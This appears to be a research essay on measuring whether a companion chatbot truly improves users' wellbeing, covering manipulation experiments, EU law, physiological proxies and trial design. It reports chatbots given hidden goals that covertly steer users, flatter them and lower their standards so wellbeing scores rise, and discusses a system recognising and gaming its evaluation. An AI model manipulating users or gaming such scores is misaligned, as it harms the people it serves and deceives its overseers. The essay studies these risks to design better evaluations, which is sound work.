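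A user's consent to influence is better evidence that the influence is legitimate than that her wellbeing rating is accurate. If she asked a chatbot to make her less ambitious and it succeeded, she has no grounds for complaint, but her rating still rose because her standard fell. Manipulation can also undermine consent, for instance when a chatbot gradually talks a user into agreeing to more influence. Her agreement before she first used the chatbot is then better evidence of legitimacy than her agreement six months later.

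In the endorsement test, evaluators ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Carroll and colleagues also recommend this test, which captures something prior consent misses, because people can't always predict which changes they will be glad of. But the influence may have shaped the approval, as with Bob once he believed the conspiracy theories. If a chatbot persuades a user to want less, it has probably also persuaded her that wanting less is wise.

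An evaluator can reduce this circularity by telling people what the system did and asking them again after some time without it. Suppose the user who gave up on nursing learns that the chatbot discourages everyone, whatever their prospects, and hasn't used it for a month. If she's still glad she gave up, her approval is better evidence than it was when she talked to the chatbot every night. It could still be a result of the chatbot's influence, since her new standards may outlast the conversations that produced them. Disapproval would be stronger evidence than approval, because she would be objecting despite any influence toward approving.

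### What experiments on manipulation measure

Recent experiments show that people's approval can reveal little about how a system influenced them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided imaginary money between two funds or chose between two invented food supplements. They then discussed the topic with the chatbot or read one-sided information cards, and answered again.

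The chatbot always had a hidden goal of moving people towards one option. In one version the researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques, while in the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and making people doubt their own perceptions.

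| Public policy studies | Information cards | Chatbot with a goal only | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a manipulative technique | – | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| People who switched sides, among those who started out opposed to its goal | 31% | 46% | About 49% |
| Average rating for helpfulness (1–5) | – | 4.25 | 4.24 |

The chatbot told to manipulate used these techniques over three times as often, but it didn't change significantly more minds, and people found it just as helpful. They rated it slightly less balanced (3.50 against 3.70), so some may have noticed a difference. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in people's beliefs, perhaps because they put people off.

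The results varied a lot by subject. Among people whose initial choice of fund didn't conflict with the goal, 17% of those who read the cards moved much further towards the favoured fund, compared with 42% and 49% of those who talked to the two versions of the chatbot. With food supplements, the chatbot given only a goal was less effective than the cards (50% against 58%). So an evaluator shouldn't assume that a chatbot which passes a test about investments will be harmless in conversations about people's lives. The researchers list companionship and mental health among the areas that still need testing.

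A change of mind in these studies doesn't prove manipulation, because the chatbot also gave people ordinary arguments. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call the outcome persuasive efficacy and measure the techniques separately. The separation is useful, but their list of techniques would need changes to suit a wellbeing survey. It would cover a chatbot that made users feel guilty about low ratings, but none of the eight techniques clearly covers a well-timed gratitude exercise or an honest-sounding argument for wanting less.

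Every chatbot in these studies had a hidden goal. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial, with 233 people, that included a chatbot without one. Some participants discussed imaginary emotional problems, such as a conflict with somebody, and rated four ways of responding. The researchers had designed one response to be the best and three to be harmful, such as blaming oneself. People switched to a harmful response in 12.8% of cases after talking to a chatbot designed to help them, and in 42.3% after talking to one designed to covertly promote a harmful response.

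Yet 86.4% of people found the manipulative chatbot helpful, compared with 87.1% for the honest one. Only 8.1% mentioned signs of a hidden motive, though the researchers hadn't asked about this directly. A third chatbot, also given a list of psychological tactics, did about as much harm but got a somewhat lower helpfulness rating (75.6%). The problems were imaginary, so people may have been less careful than they would be with their own. Calling a chatbot helpful is also weaker than endorsing its influence, particularly before anyone has revealed its hidden motive. Even so, a company with only these ratings would have had no reason to worry about the first manipulative chatbot.

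### The legal definition in the European Union

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by making them appreciably less able to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely.

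The ban combines several criteria for manipulation that philosophers treat as rivals. It covers subliminal techniques, which bypass reason, deception, which is trickery, and impairing an informed decision, which is close to Renzo's view. Because the law covers effects as well as aims, a company can't escape it just by showing that it meant no harm. In its guidelines on the ban, also from February 2025, the European Commission recognises that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn better feedback from people. That description could cover a chatbot that was selected for high ratings but has no plan to raise them.

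The guidelines allow open persuasion and treatment. One example is a chatbot that helps people quit smoking. Its users may find quitting stressful and uncomfortable, but the Commission doesn't regard that as significant harm.

The harm condition makes the ban much narrower than what an evaluator needs. Akbulut and colleagues study less serious effects, partly because it would be unethical to harm participants and partly because small harms to many people can add up. A chatbot might well break the law by getting a vulnerable user to stop taking her medication. Getting a million users to type an 8 instead of a 6 would make the company's wellbeing score useless, but it almost certainly wouldn't break the law, because typing the wrong number does them no significant harm.

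## Behavioural and physiological measures as alternatives

A company that doubts its users' wellbeing ratings could measure their behaviour or physiology instead. Users may give a high rating to be kind to a chatbot, but they are unlikely to sleep longer or produce less of a stress hormone for that reason. An alternative measure should still track wellbeing closely, and it shouldn't intrude too much on users' privacy or take too much effort. The chatbot also shouldn't be able to change it without improving users' lives. Behavioural measures tend to fail this last requirement, while physiological measures tend not to track wellbeing closely enough.

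### Continued use and willingness to pay

Companies already know how much people use their products, and economists often treat the price people put on a product as a measure of its benefit to them. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, tested this reasoning on more than 1,000 American college students. Students named the payment they would want for switching off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They knew the researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to people whose answers implied they would accept. A student who exaggerated could therefore miss an offer she would have liked.

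The researchers then changed what everyone else at the university would do.

| Who switches off for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, while others get the same offer and some accept | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students (average among users) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All participating students (average including non-users) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

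The first row shows the usual measure of a product's value, by which about 90% of users benefit. Yet the average user would pay to have the platform switched off for everyone. Among users who wanted this, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Only 5% of students wanted to live in a world without Maps, an app with no social side.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the experiment, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it, perhaps because a month's break isn't the same as TikTok never existing. Students may also feel more social pressure than other people.

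A companion chatbot puts less of this pressure on users, because their friends don't leave them out if they stop talking to it. But people can get attached to it, and in the trial by Kirk and colleagues some people wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. If a chatbot made goodbyes painful, people would spend more time with it and want more money to give it up. Usage data cost almost nothing to collect, but they are also the measure a chatbot can most easily raise without helping anybody.

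### Leaving a job, a partner or a home

Leaving something is better evidence because it usually takes effort. Kaiser and Oswald showed that reported satisfaction predicts leaving. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that in their results, people who rated their jobs 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting.

But such events are rare. In Kaiser and Oswald's surveys, about 10% of people a year changed jobs and only 1% to 2% separated from a partner. If a chatbot reduced yearly job changes from 10% to 9%, an evaluator would need to follow about 13,500 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

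Once a chatbot has given advice, it also becomes unclear whether leaving a job or a marriage is a good or bad sign. In an ordinary survey, a resignation suggests that the job was bad. If a chatbot helped somebody find the courage to resign, the resignation may itself be an improvement. A chatbot that advised patience would reduce separations partly by keeping people in unhappy marriages. Evaluators could ask people some months later whether they were glad they had left, but the answers would again be self-reports.

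### Sleep, company and progress on goals

Sleep is a more everyday measure. *A meta-analysis of longitudinal studies on the interplay between sleep, mental health* found that, across six studies of adolescents, better sleep correlated at 0.18 with later wellbeing. The results varied a lot between studies, and much of what counted as better sleep, such as fewer insomnia symptoms, is usually self-reported. A watch can measure sleep without asking the wearer, but it relies heavily on stillness and can record lying awake as sleep.

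A chatbot can change sleep directly, by reminding people to go to bed or by keeping them up late talking. This influence is less of a problem than it would be for most measures, because good sleep is worth having even if it doesn't change life satisfaction. But an evaluator who found that users slept longer would learn something about their health and only a little about how their lives were going.

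Time spent with other people is also hard for a chatbot to fake, because someone else has to be present. But people can spend the same number of hours with others and enjoy them less, as seems to have happened in the three-week sycophancy trial. Measuring this time without asking people is also intrusive. The psychologist Matthias Mehl and his colleagues have had people carry recorders that capture short snippets of sound through the day, but the recorders also pick up the people they talk to. A phone can detect other phones nearby, but not whether they belong to friends or to strangers on a bus.

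Progress on stated goals has an advantage over the other measures because it uses the person's own idea of a better life. Suppose new users write down in January what they want from the year, and in July a researcher who doesn't know which of them had access to the chatbot checks what they have done. Suppose one of them wanted to become a nurse and has made no progress, even though her wellbeing rating has risen from 6 to 7. The check would detect an influence that her rating alone would not reveal.

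This measure counts every abandoned goal as a failure, even when the person had a good reason to give it up. It judges people by what they wanted in January, so it carries the same risk of lock-in as any rule based on earlier preferences. A company could also inflate the results by having the chatbot help write the goals, since it might suggest easy ones. Recording the goals before people first use the chatbot prevents this.

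### Reports by friends and family

Evaluators can ask someone who knows the user well to rate the user's wellbeing. In 2009 the psychologists Leann Schneider and Ulrich Schimmack pooled studies that compared people's ratings of their own wellbeing with ratings by friends or relatives, and found an average correlation of 0.42. Agreement is far from perfect, but the correlation is higher than for any of the physiological measures below.

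Other people's reports can also detect the effects of a treatment. *Meta-analyses of positive psychology interventions* includes a 2003 trial of a gratitude exercise that had nearly the same effect on positive feelings whether participants rated themselves (a correlation of 0.27) or observers rated them (0.26). This suggests that participants weren't just being polite when they rated themselves. But only 52 people had observer ratings, so the 95% interval around 0.26 runs from about zero to 0.50.

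An observer's report is useful here because the chatbot hasn't talked to the observer. If the chatbot persuades a user to expect less from life, his sister still judges his life by her own standards, and may notice that he has stopped seeing people. The user's fondness for the chatbot is also unlikely to affect her answer.

The chatbot can still influence the sister indirectly, because much of what she knows comes from the user, and a user who keeps saying she has never been happier will probably convince her sister. The sister is a better witness to things she can see, such as whether the user laughs, goes out or picks quarrels. If both sisters use the chatbot, the advantage mostly disappears. Asking a relative also reduces the user's privacy, since she has to agree to somebody else discussing her life, and it leaves out users with nobody to nominate, who are likely to be among the loneliest.

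### Why reports and behaviour often disagree

Psychologists often measure the same trait with a questionnaire and a behavioural task, and the results correlate only weakly. In *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, Dang, King and Inzlicht cite large studies and meta-analyses of self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity, in which the average correlations ranged from 0 to 0.20.

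One cause is that many tasks are unreliable. Reliability here means how well a measure tells people apart:

*reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance)*

In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word is printed. Nearly everyone slows by a similar amount when the word "green" is printed in red. This consistency makes the effect easy to demonstrate, but it leaves little variance between people, so the task is a poor way to rank them. Dang and colleagues call this the reliability paradox, after earlier work by Hedge and others.

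Low reliability limits the correlation that anyone can observe:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)*

If two measures have a true correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the observed correlation will be 0.3.

Some reliable tasks also correlate weakly with questionnaires, so unreliability isn't the whole explanation. The two methods may measure different things, since tasks show what people can do when they try in an artificial situation, while people answering questionnaires report how they usually behave across many real ones. For example, manipulative and narcissistic people report less empathy than others but do no worse on reliable tests of it, so they seem able to empathise but not inclined to.

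A gap between self-reports and behaviour is weak evidence that the reports are distorted. Suppose a chatbot's users report more self-control but do no better on a test of it. The chatbot may have inflated their reports by flattering them, but reported and tested self-control are nearly unrelated even in people who have never used a chatbot. The weak correlation also does not show that the report, rather than the test, is wrong.

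The reliability paradox is mildly encouraging for evaluators, who usually want to know whether a group changed and don't need to rank its members. A task that affects nearly everybody to the same degree can work well for that. Dang and colleagues also note that tasks may track short-term changes within one person. In one study, momentary changes in performance on a test of impulse control predicted snacking in the next hour, although people who generally did worse on the test didn't snack more.

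None of the five traits was wellbeing, and resigning from a job is very different from taking a two-minute test. The range of 0 to 0.20 is therefore a reason to be cautious about tasks, but it is weak evidence about records of what people do over months.

Implicit tests don't seem to be a good replacement for self-reports, although inferring attitudes from things like reaction times is an appealing way to avoid the effects of respondents' wish to please. Dang and colleagues consider the best-known one, the implicit association test, a poor measure of differences between people. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings* that Olivier Corneille and Bertram Gawronski argue that self-reports are generally superior to implicit measures.

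### Cortisol

The body releases the hormone cortisol in response to stress, so unhappy people might be expected to have more of it. Pooled across studies, the correlation between momentary cortisol and wellbeing is in the expected direction but only about −0.06. Two markers of inflammation in the blood have similarly weak correlations with wellbeing, at −0.07 and −0.05.

*Diurnal cortisol and mental well-being in middle and older age* (Stafford, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2017) combined four British studies. Among 7,515 people, a morning cortisol level one standard deviation higher was associated with a difference of 0.02 points on a wellbeing scale that runs from 14 to 70 (interval −0.17 to 0.21). Cortisol varies from day to day, and the reliability of a morning sample was only 0.55. But by the formula above, a true correlation of 0.3 would still have appeared as about 0.2, and this result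 rules out an observed correlation much above 0.03. Evening cortisol had a slightly stronger association with wellbeing, but it was not statistically significant and weakened when the researchers adjusted for weight, smoking and social class.

Measuring cortisol in hair avoids the daily variation in cortisol levels. Hair grows about a centimetre a month, so the three centimetres closest to the scalp reflect the past three months. *Longitudinal associations between well‐being, hair cortisol, and self‐reported health* (Lawes and Eid, 2024) compared hair cortisol with eight aspects of wellbeing, including life satisfaction and momentary happiness. The study collected samples every three months for a year from 726 German workers, who had joined when they were likely to lose their jobs. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.10, and none was significant in the expected direction.

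Cortisol seems to respond mainly to particular kinds of stress, such as situations people can't control or in which others judge them. The absence of stress also isn't the same as wellbeing. *Hormones and Well-being* warns that studies linking hormones to stress or depression may reveal nothing about wellbeing.

Hair cortisol would be almost impossible for a chatbot to influence by being kind to respondents or persuading them about the survey, but that is little use when cortisol doesn't track what the evaluator wants to know. Hair samples are also hard to collect. Only 726 of the 2,449 people in the German panel sent in a valid one, and two thirds of those 726 were women, perhaps partly because the study excluded people with very short hair.

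### Heart-rate variability

Heart-rate variability is the normal variation in the time between heartbeats. *Associations Between Positive Affect and Heart Rate Variability* (Schneider, Rominger and Schwerdtfeger, 2025) reviewed 36 studies with 5,501 participants. Positive feelings were associated with higher variability more often than with lower, most consistently at rest, but many studies found no relationship.

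Part of the confusion comes from arousal, or how activated a person is, as distinct from how good they feel. Excitement and fear are both high in arousal, while contentment and boredom are both low. In one study in the review, variability was lower when people felt excited than when they felt calm and content, though both are good feelings. If a chatbot made its users' days more exciting, their variability could fall and be misread as a sign that they felt worse.

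Movement also makes heart measurements harder to interpret. In *Heart Rate Variability's Association with Positive and Negative Affect in Daily Life*, people wore heart monitors for a week, and physical activity was associated with a faster heart rate and lower variability. After adjustment for posture and activity, the standard short-term measure of variability was unrelated to positive feelings. Heart rate was slightly higher when people felt good (a standardised coefficient of 0.14), presumably because they were more aroused.

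Heart rate variability is also a poor measure of life satisfaction. *A Systematic Review of Associations Between Interoception, Vagal Tone, and Emotional Regulation* describes a study in which it explained about 2% of differences in cheerfulness (a correlation of about 0.14) and was unrelated to life satisfaction. *The Complex Construct of Wellbeing and the Role of Vagal Function* reports that several large studies found no direct association between heart rate variability and wellbeing, and suggests treating vagal activity as one influence on wellbeing rather than a substitute measure of it.

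Unlike hair cortisol, heart rate variability is easy to change. In a study of Fitbit users, one kind of variability was over 20% higher in young people who walked 12,000 to 13,000 steps a day than in those who walked 5,000 to 6,000. Breathing affects it too. *The Effects of Heart Rhythm Meditation on Vagal Tone and Well-being* concluded that a meditation practice produces large swings in heart rate and so raises variability. Most people who practised regularly also reported higher wellbeing, so the rise may have accompanied a real benefit. But a chatbot could raise the readings by leading users through a minute of slow breathing before each one, while doing little else for them.

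### Skin, face and brain

Skin conductance measures small changes in sweating, and it indicates arousal much more clearly than pleasantness. In a 1993 experiment, Peter Lang and his colleagues showed people emotional pictures. Skin conductance rose with how arousing people found a picture, whether it was pleasant or horrible, while activity in the muscles for smiling and frowning followed how pleasant they found it. Skin conductance alone is therefore nearly useless for evaluating wellbeing, because both delight and dread can raise it.

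Facial expression has some connection with pleasantness. Kaiser and Oswald mention research in which the intensity of people's smiles in Facebook photos correlated with their wellbeing scores about two years later. But people choose which photos to post, and they smile out of politeness or embarrassment as well as happiness. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2019 and found that angry people scowl less than a third of the time, and that people also scowl when they aren't angry. A chatbot could get more smiles by telling jokes, so a camera would at best measure how amusing the conversation was, and using one would mean filming people in their homes.

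Brain measures are the most expensive, and scanning a chatbot's users every month would be impractical. *A systematic review of the neural correlates of well-being* (2023) covered 56 studies and found no consistent associations between brain measures and wellbeing. The 11 studies that recorded electrical activity from the scalp suggested that happier people have relatively more activity on the left side, but the scanning studies found associations in many different regions.

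### What a weak correlation costs

Suppose a chatbot really raises users' life satisfaction by one point (half a standard deviation). The table shows how many people an evaluator would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with each measure, assuming the measure moves in proportion to its correlation with reported wellbeing.

| Measure | Correlation | Expected change (standard deviations) | People per group |
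|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction question | – | 0.50 | 63 |
| Report by a friend or relative | 0.42 | 0.21 | 360 |
| Sleep | 0.18 | 0.09 | 1,900 |
| Heart-rate variability | 0.14 | 0.07 | 3,200 |
| Momentary cortisol | −0.06 | −0.03 | 17,000 |

A large company could recruit 3,200 people, so sample size alone doesn't rule these measures out. The bigger worry is that a difference of 0.07 standard deviations could easily have another cause, such as users walking a little more.

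These correlations are also probably too high for this purpose, since most of them compare different people, and an evaluator needs to detect changes within the same people. Lawes and Eid found a correlation of 0.66 between people's general level of self-rated health and their general life satisfaction, but when they looked at how far a person's health was above or below its usual level, its correlation with life satisfaction at the time was only 0.16.

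### Phones and watches

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that a system can respond properly to people's wellbeing only if somebody measures it continuously. Surveying people that often would be a nuisance, but phones and watches can record movement, location, sleep, heart rate and screen use without any effort from their owner. Researchers train a model to predict people's wellbeing ratings from these records, and hope that it can eventually replace the survey questions.

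Such a model's apparent accuracy depends on which users it is tested on. Suppose the standard deviation of life satisfaction is 1.8 points between users and 0.9 points from week to week for the same user. Differences between users then make up 80% of the variance. A model could identify each user from their commute and bedtime, and predict their usual rating every week. Its predictions for later weeks from the same users would correlate with their ratings at about 0.89, but it would have no basis for predicting new users' ratings and could not detect a change in anyone's life satisfaction.

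An evaluator can detect the first failure by testing the model on new people. In 2022, Xuhai Xu and colleagues tested 18 algorithms for detecting depression on groups they hadn't been trained on, using phone and wristband data collected from several hundred American students over four years. They concluded that none yet generalised well enough. To detect the second failure, the evaluator has to check whether predicted changes match changes in the same person's ratings.

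The chatbot can also influence some of these records. A long evening conversation adds screen time, delays sleep and keeps the user on the sofa, whether or not it affects the rest of her life. Location and movement data are somewhat harder for the chatbot to influence, but they reveal where she lives, works, worships and sees a doctor, so many users would reasonably prefer to answer one question a month.

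### Limits in European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which also bans manipulation, prohibits AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices, heart rate or typing rhythm. An employer may not, for example, use AI to judge from camera footage whether staff are happy with a new chatbot. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the medical exception doesn't cover monitoring general wellbeing or stress levels at work.

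This rule still allows employers to ask employees how they feel and to analyse the words they write, although data protection law applies. The ban does not cover companion chatbots that people use at home. Where emotion recognition is not banned, the Act classes it as high-risk and requires those who use it to inform the people concerned.

The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, cite doubts about whether these systems work at all, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. They also cite the imbalance of power at work and in education. This second reason would apply even to an accurate system, because an employee can leave a survey question blank more easily than she can control what her heart rate reveals.

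### The calibration problem

Every correlation in this section compares a measure with what people reported. Kaiser and Oswald point out that to conclude that a brain or blood reading shows happiness, researchers first have to assume that the reported happiness numbers mean something. If those numbers are wrong, the error carries over to how the reading is interpreted.

Suppose that among people without a chatbot, those who rate their lives one point higher sleep 10 minutes longer. Chatbot users rate their lives one point higher than non-users but sleep only 3 minutes longer. The sleep difference would suggest that their lives have improved by 0.3 points. But if half of the variance in ordinary ratings is random error, the 10-minute figure is too low. The true difference is 20 minutes for each point of real life satisfaction, so the improvement is only 0.15 points. Both estimates are valid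 only if the chatbot affects sleep solely by making people's lives better.

Physiological measures can't yet be used to correct self-reports of wellbeing in the way that thermometers are used to correct the feeling of hot and cold. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what they felt. Different thermometers also agreed closely with each other, so scientists could trust the readings even when they contradicted the feeling. For example, well water feels warmer in winter, but a thermometer shows that it is no warmer than in summer. Cortisol, heart-rate variability and brain scans barely agree with people's reports of their wellbeing, and they respond to different things.

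An imperfect measure can reveal that a chatbot has distorted people's answers, provided the chatbot can't influence that measure by the same route. Ordinary ratings contain errors from moods, the weather and the order of the questions. A sister's report or a sleep record calibrated against those ratings will contain some of the same errors. But if the people in the calibration study never used the chatbot, the calibration won't build in the effect of six months of its flattery. If flattery raises users' ratings by lowering their standards, there is no obvious reason for them to sleep longer or for their sisters to see an improvement.

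Calibrating on the chatbot's own users removes this protection. Users who are fond of it may give high wellbeing ratings and also talk to it late into the evening. A model trained on their data will then predict higher wellbeing from late-evening phone use. Any update that keeps people talking later will raise their predicted wellbeing, even without new self-reports.

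## Designing an evaluation the system cannot easily steer

No single measure is both close to wellbeing and out of the chatbot's reach, but an evaluator can combine several in one trial. Suppose the company has released the version of its companion chatbot whose users rated their lives highest, and wants to know whether it improves people's lives. The trial could run like this:

1. An independent body, such as a university, publishes what it will measure and which results would count as harm.
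2. It recruits people who have never used the chatbot. They rate their lives, write down their goals for the year and name a friend or relative who can report on how they are doing.
3. It randomly assigns them to four groups. One gets the version selected for high ratings, one gets a version that the company didn't select that way, one gets a journaling app and one gets nothing.
4. For six months it contacts everyone by text message at random times.
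5. Everyone then spends a month without the journaling app or any companion chatbot, and answers again.
6. It surveys everybody who started, including people who gave up in the first week.
7. It compares changes in life satisfaction, the score the company used for selection, with changes in held-out measures, which played no part in training or selecting the chatbot.

Deciding in advance what counts as harm matters because different measures can support different conclusions. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives the examples of a chatbot that keeps endorsing what users say, users who ask it for more advice, and users who grow less satisfied with other people. The first is a behaviour of the chatbot, the second is a change in use, and the third is a reported outcome. A company that chose among them after seeing the results could pick the most flattering one.

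### Keeping the questions away from the chatbot

Having a university text the survey to users at random times mostly prevents the chatbot from affecting their mood just before they answer. The company that runs the chatbot shouldn't receive the questions, the survey dates or anyone's answers during the trial, because it could use them to adjust the chatbot.

The company also shouldn't know which accounts belong to participants. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. If the independent body buys ordinary subscriptions for participants, the company can't easily give them special treatment.

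Users can still reveal the survey to the chatbot. Someone who mentions that a researcher asked how her life was going has more or less told it the question, and a chatbot with a memory may bring the subject up again. The evaluator can ask participants not to discuss the survey, but some will anyway.

Independent questioning also doesn't stop users who are fond of the chatbot from wanting to speak well of it. Comparing them with the journaling group helps, because its members may feel some loyalty to their app too. Suppose chatbot users end up 0.15 standard deviations above the group given no app and 0.03 above the journaling group. Most of the gain then probably comes from things the two apps share, such as a daily pause to reflect, hope of improvement or politeness to the researchers. The chatbot may still be worth having, but the company has little evidence that it does more good than the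 journaling app.

### After people stop using it

After a month without the chatbot, respondents no longer feel the lift from their last conversation, and their wish to be kind to it has probably weakened. Their lower standards may last longer, so the break (a "washout") doesn't remove every kind of influence.

Collecting wellbeing ratings only after people stop using the system can hide a real benefit. A chatbot may comfort a lonely man only on the evenings he uses it, and he may miss it badly at first, so his ratings after he stops could be low even though it helped him. The evaluator therefore needs ratings from both during and after use. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), a proposal for studying emotional conversations with AI, recommends reporting evidence separately for single responses, whole conversations, long-term use and the time after use ends.

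A trial's findings can depend on when it follows up with participants. Zhao and colleagues compared people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks with people who gave them up for one day, and found no significant difference in feelings of competence or autonomy at the end of the two weeks. Two weeks later, when participants were free to use AI again, both measures were 0.18 standard deviations higher in the two-week group. Loneliness also fell more among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer. A trial that recruits only new users may miss effects that take a year to build up, so a second trial in which existing users stop using AI would be worth running.

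A survey inside the app never reaches people who have quit. In *Living with AI Companions*, 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey had stopped using chatbots, and the main results were similar with and without them. But another 743 people never answered that survey. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman correction, which models who responds. The correction depends on assumptions about why people didn't respond, which nobody can fully check without reaching those people.

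### Two comparisons that expose influence on answers

The first comparison is between people who use the selected version of the chatbot and people who use unselected versions. If the company chose its version from a hundred, the evaluator can pick ten of the others at random and divide the unselected group among them, so that the result doesn't depend on one odd version. If the company trained the chatbot on wellbeing ratings, the evaluator needs a copy trained the same way but without those ratings. Both groups then talk to a companion chatbot and have similar reasons to be grateful to it, so a difference between them should come from the selection or training.

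The second comparison is between gains on the trained question and gains on held-out measures. Friends' reports and progress on goals the user wrote down beforehand are better held-out measures than a reworded life satisfaction question, because flattery affects them less directly. A user who has lowered her standards will probably give a higher answer to both the trained question and the reworded one.

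Even a real improvement should produce a smaller gain in friends' reports than in self-reports, because friends' reports track life satisfaction only loosely. At the correlation of 0.42 found in earlier studies, a real gain of 0.30 standard deviations would raise friends' reports by about 0.13 standard deviations. The unselected version provides a rough check on that ratio.

The invented results below are differences from the journaling group, in standard deviations. The first row shows the result for the unselected version, and the other rows show possible results for the selected version.

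| Result | Life satisfaction during use | Life satisfaction after the break | Friends' reports during use | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected version | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | A small benefit |
| Everything rises | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.13 | Selection found a better chatbot |
| Only ratings during use rise | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Passing moods or a wish to please |
| Ratings rise and stay up, but friends see no change | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.04 | Lower standards |
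| Ratings and friends' reports rise, but ratings fall after the break | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.13 | A benefit that depends on continued use |

If all the measures rise, friends may still have taken the user's word for it, so progress on her goals would be a useful second check. If only ratings during use rise, the extra 0.20 probably doesn't reflect a lasting benefit, though a pleasant mood has some value while it lasts. A demand test could help separate a good mood from a wish to please. If ratings stay up but friends see no change, the user may worry less in ways her friends can't see. Vignettes and the then-test could help separate that from lower standards.

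None of these patterns shows whether the chatbot manipulated anyone. Comparing the versions also cannot detect any influence they all share. If the company built them all from a model trained on thumbs-up ratings, they may all flatter users. That influence would appear only in the comparisons with the journaling group and the group that received nothing.

### How many people the trial needs

For two equal groups, the usual formula is

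*people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²*

Here *d* is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a difference of 0.1, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group and 6,280 across all four groups. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations is a fifth of a point.

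| Situation | People per group |
|---|---|
| Difference of 0.1 | 1,570 |
| Difference of 0.05 | 6,280 |
| Difference of 0.1, adjusting for first ratings that correlate at 0.7 with later ones | 800 |
| Difference of 0.1, with 30% not answering the follow-up | 2,240 |
| Difference of 0.1 among actual users, but 20% of the chatbot group never use it and 10% of the comparison group use something similar | 3,200 |

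The last row assumes the evaluator compares everyone in the group they were assigned to. This keeps the groups comparable but shrinks the difference to 0.07. Dropping people who never opened the app would make the difference look larger, but could mean comparing motivated people with everyone else.

A trial can detect a rise in the score much more easily than a small improvement in people's lives. When the company chose the best of a hundred versions, the winner's ratings were 0.79 points above average, but only 0.08 points of that reflected better wellbeing. A trial could detect the higher ratings with about 100 people per group, but would need about 9,800 per group to detect the improvement in wellbeing, even if it measured wellbeing perfectly.

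The comparisons in the invented results table would also need more than 1,570 people per group. At that size, each difference between groups has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, so the evaluator could barely tell a rise of 0.13 in friends' reports from one of 0.04. Detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 1,940 people per group.

### Proposals for measuring long-term benefit

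Anderson and colleagues set out what providers should measure if they offer an optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing. Users who agree would answer follow-up questions days or weeks later on topics such as regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. Larger studies could add the PERMA-Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Providers would rerun the same evaluations after every major update and publish what each mode is trained to achieve.

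Measuring delayed outcomes is clearly better than counting thumbs-ups, and rerunning the tests would help catch an update that made the chatbot more flattering. But people who choose a wellbeing mode probably differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about the mode itself. A provider could solve this by offering the mode first to a randomly chosen group of users.

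Anderson and colleagues also want providers to train on the follow-up answers once researchers have validated them. The answers would then no longer be a held-out measure, so the provider would need another way to check the result. One of their cheaper suggestions is to reward behaviours that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping a user consider another person's perspective. This doesn't reward higher ratings directly, but someone still has to show that the behaviours lead to better lives.

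Another proposal, amandango's *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, is to have people rate each interaction with an AI product on several questions, including how it made them feel, whether it left them more able to make their own choices and how far they achieved what they wanted. A public dashboard would rank products by the results. Using several ratings can reveal trade-offs that a single score hides, such as when a chatbot makes people happier but less independent. But flattery could raise all of these ratings together, and a public ranking would give companies a reason to raise them. The dashboard would use immediate ratings because they are easy to collect, although amandango accepts that data over many years would be better.

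### What AI developers publish

Most of what developers publish about wellbeing concerns the chatbot's responses. In tests of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

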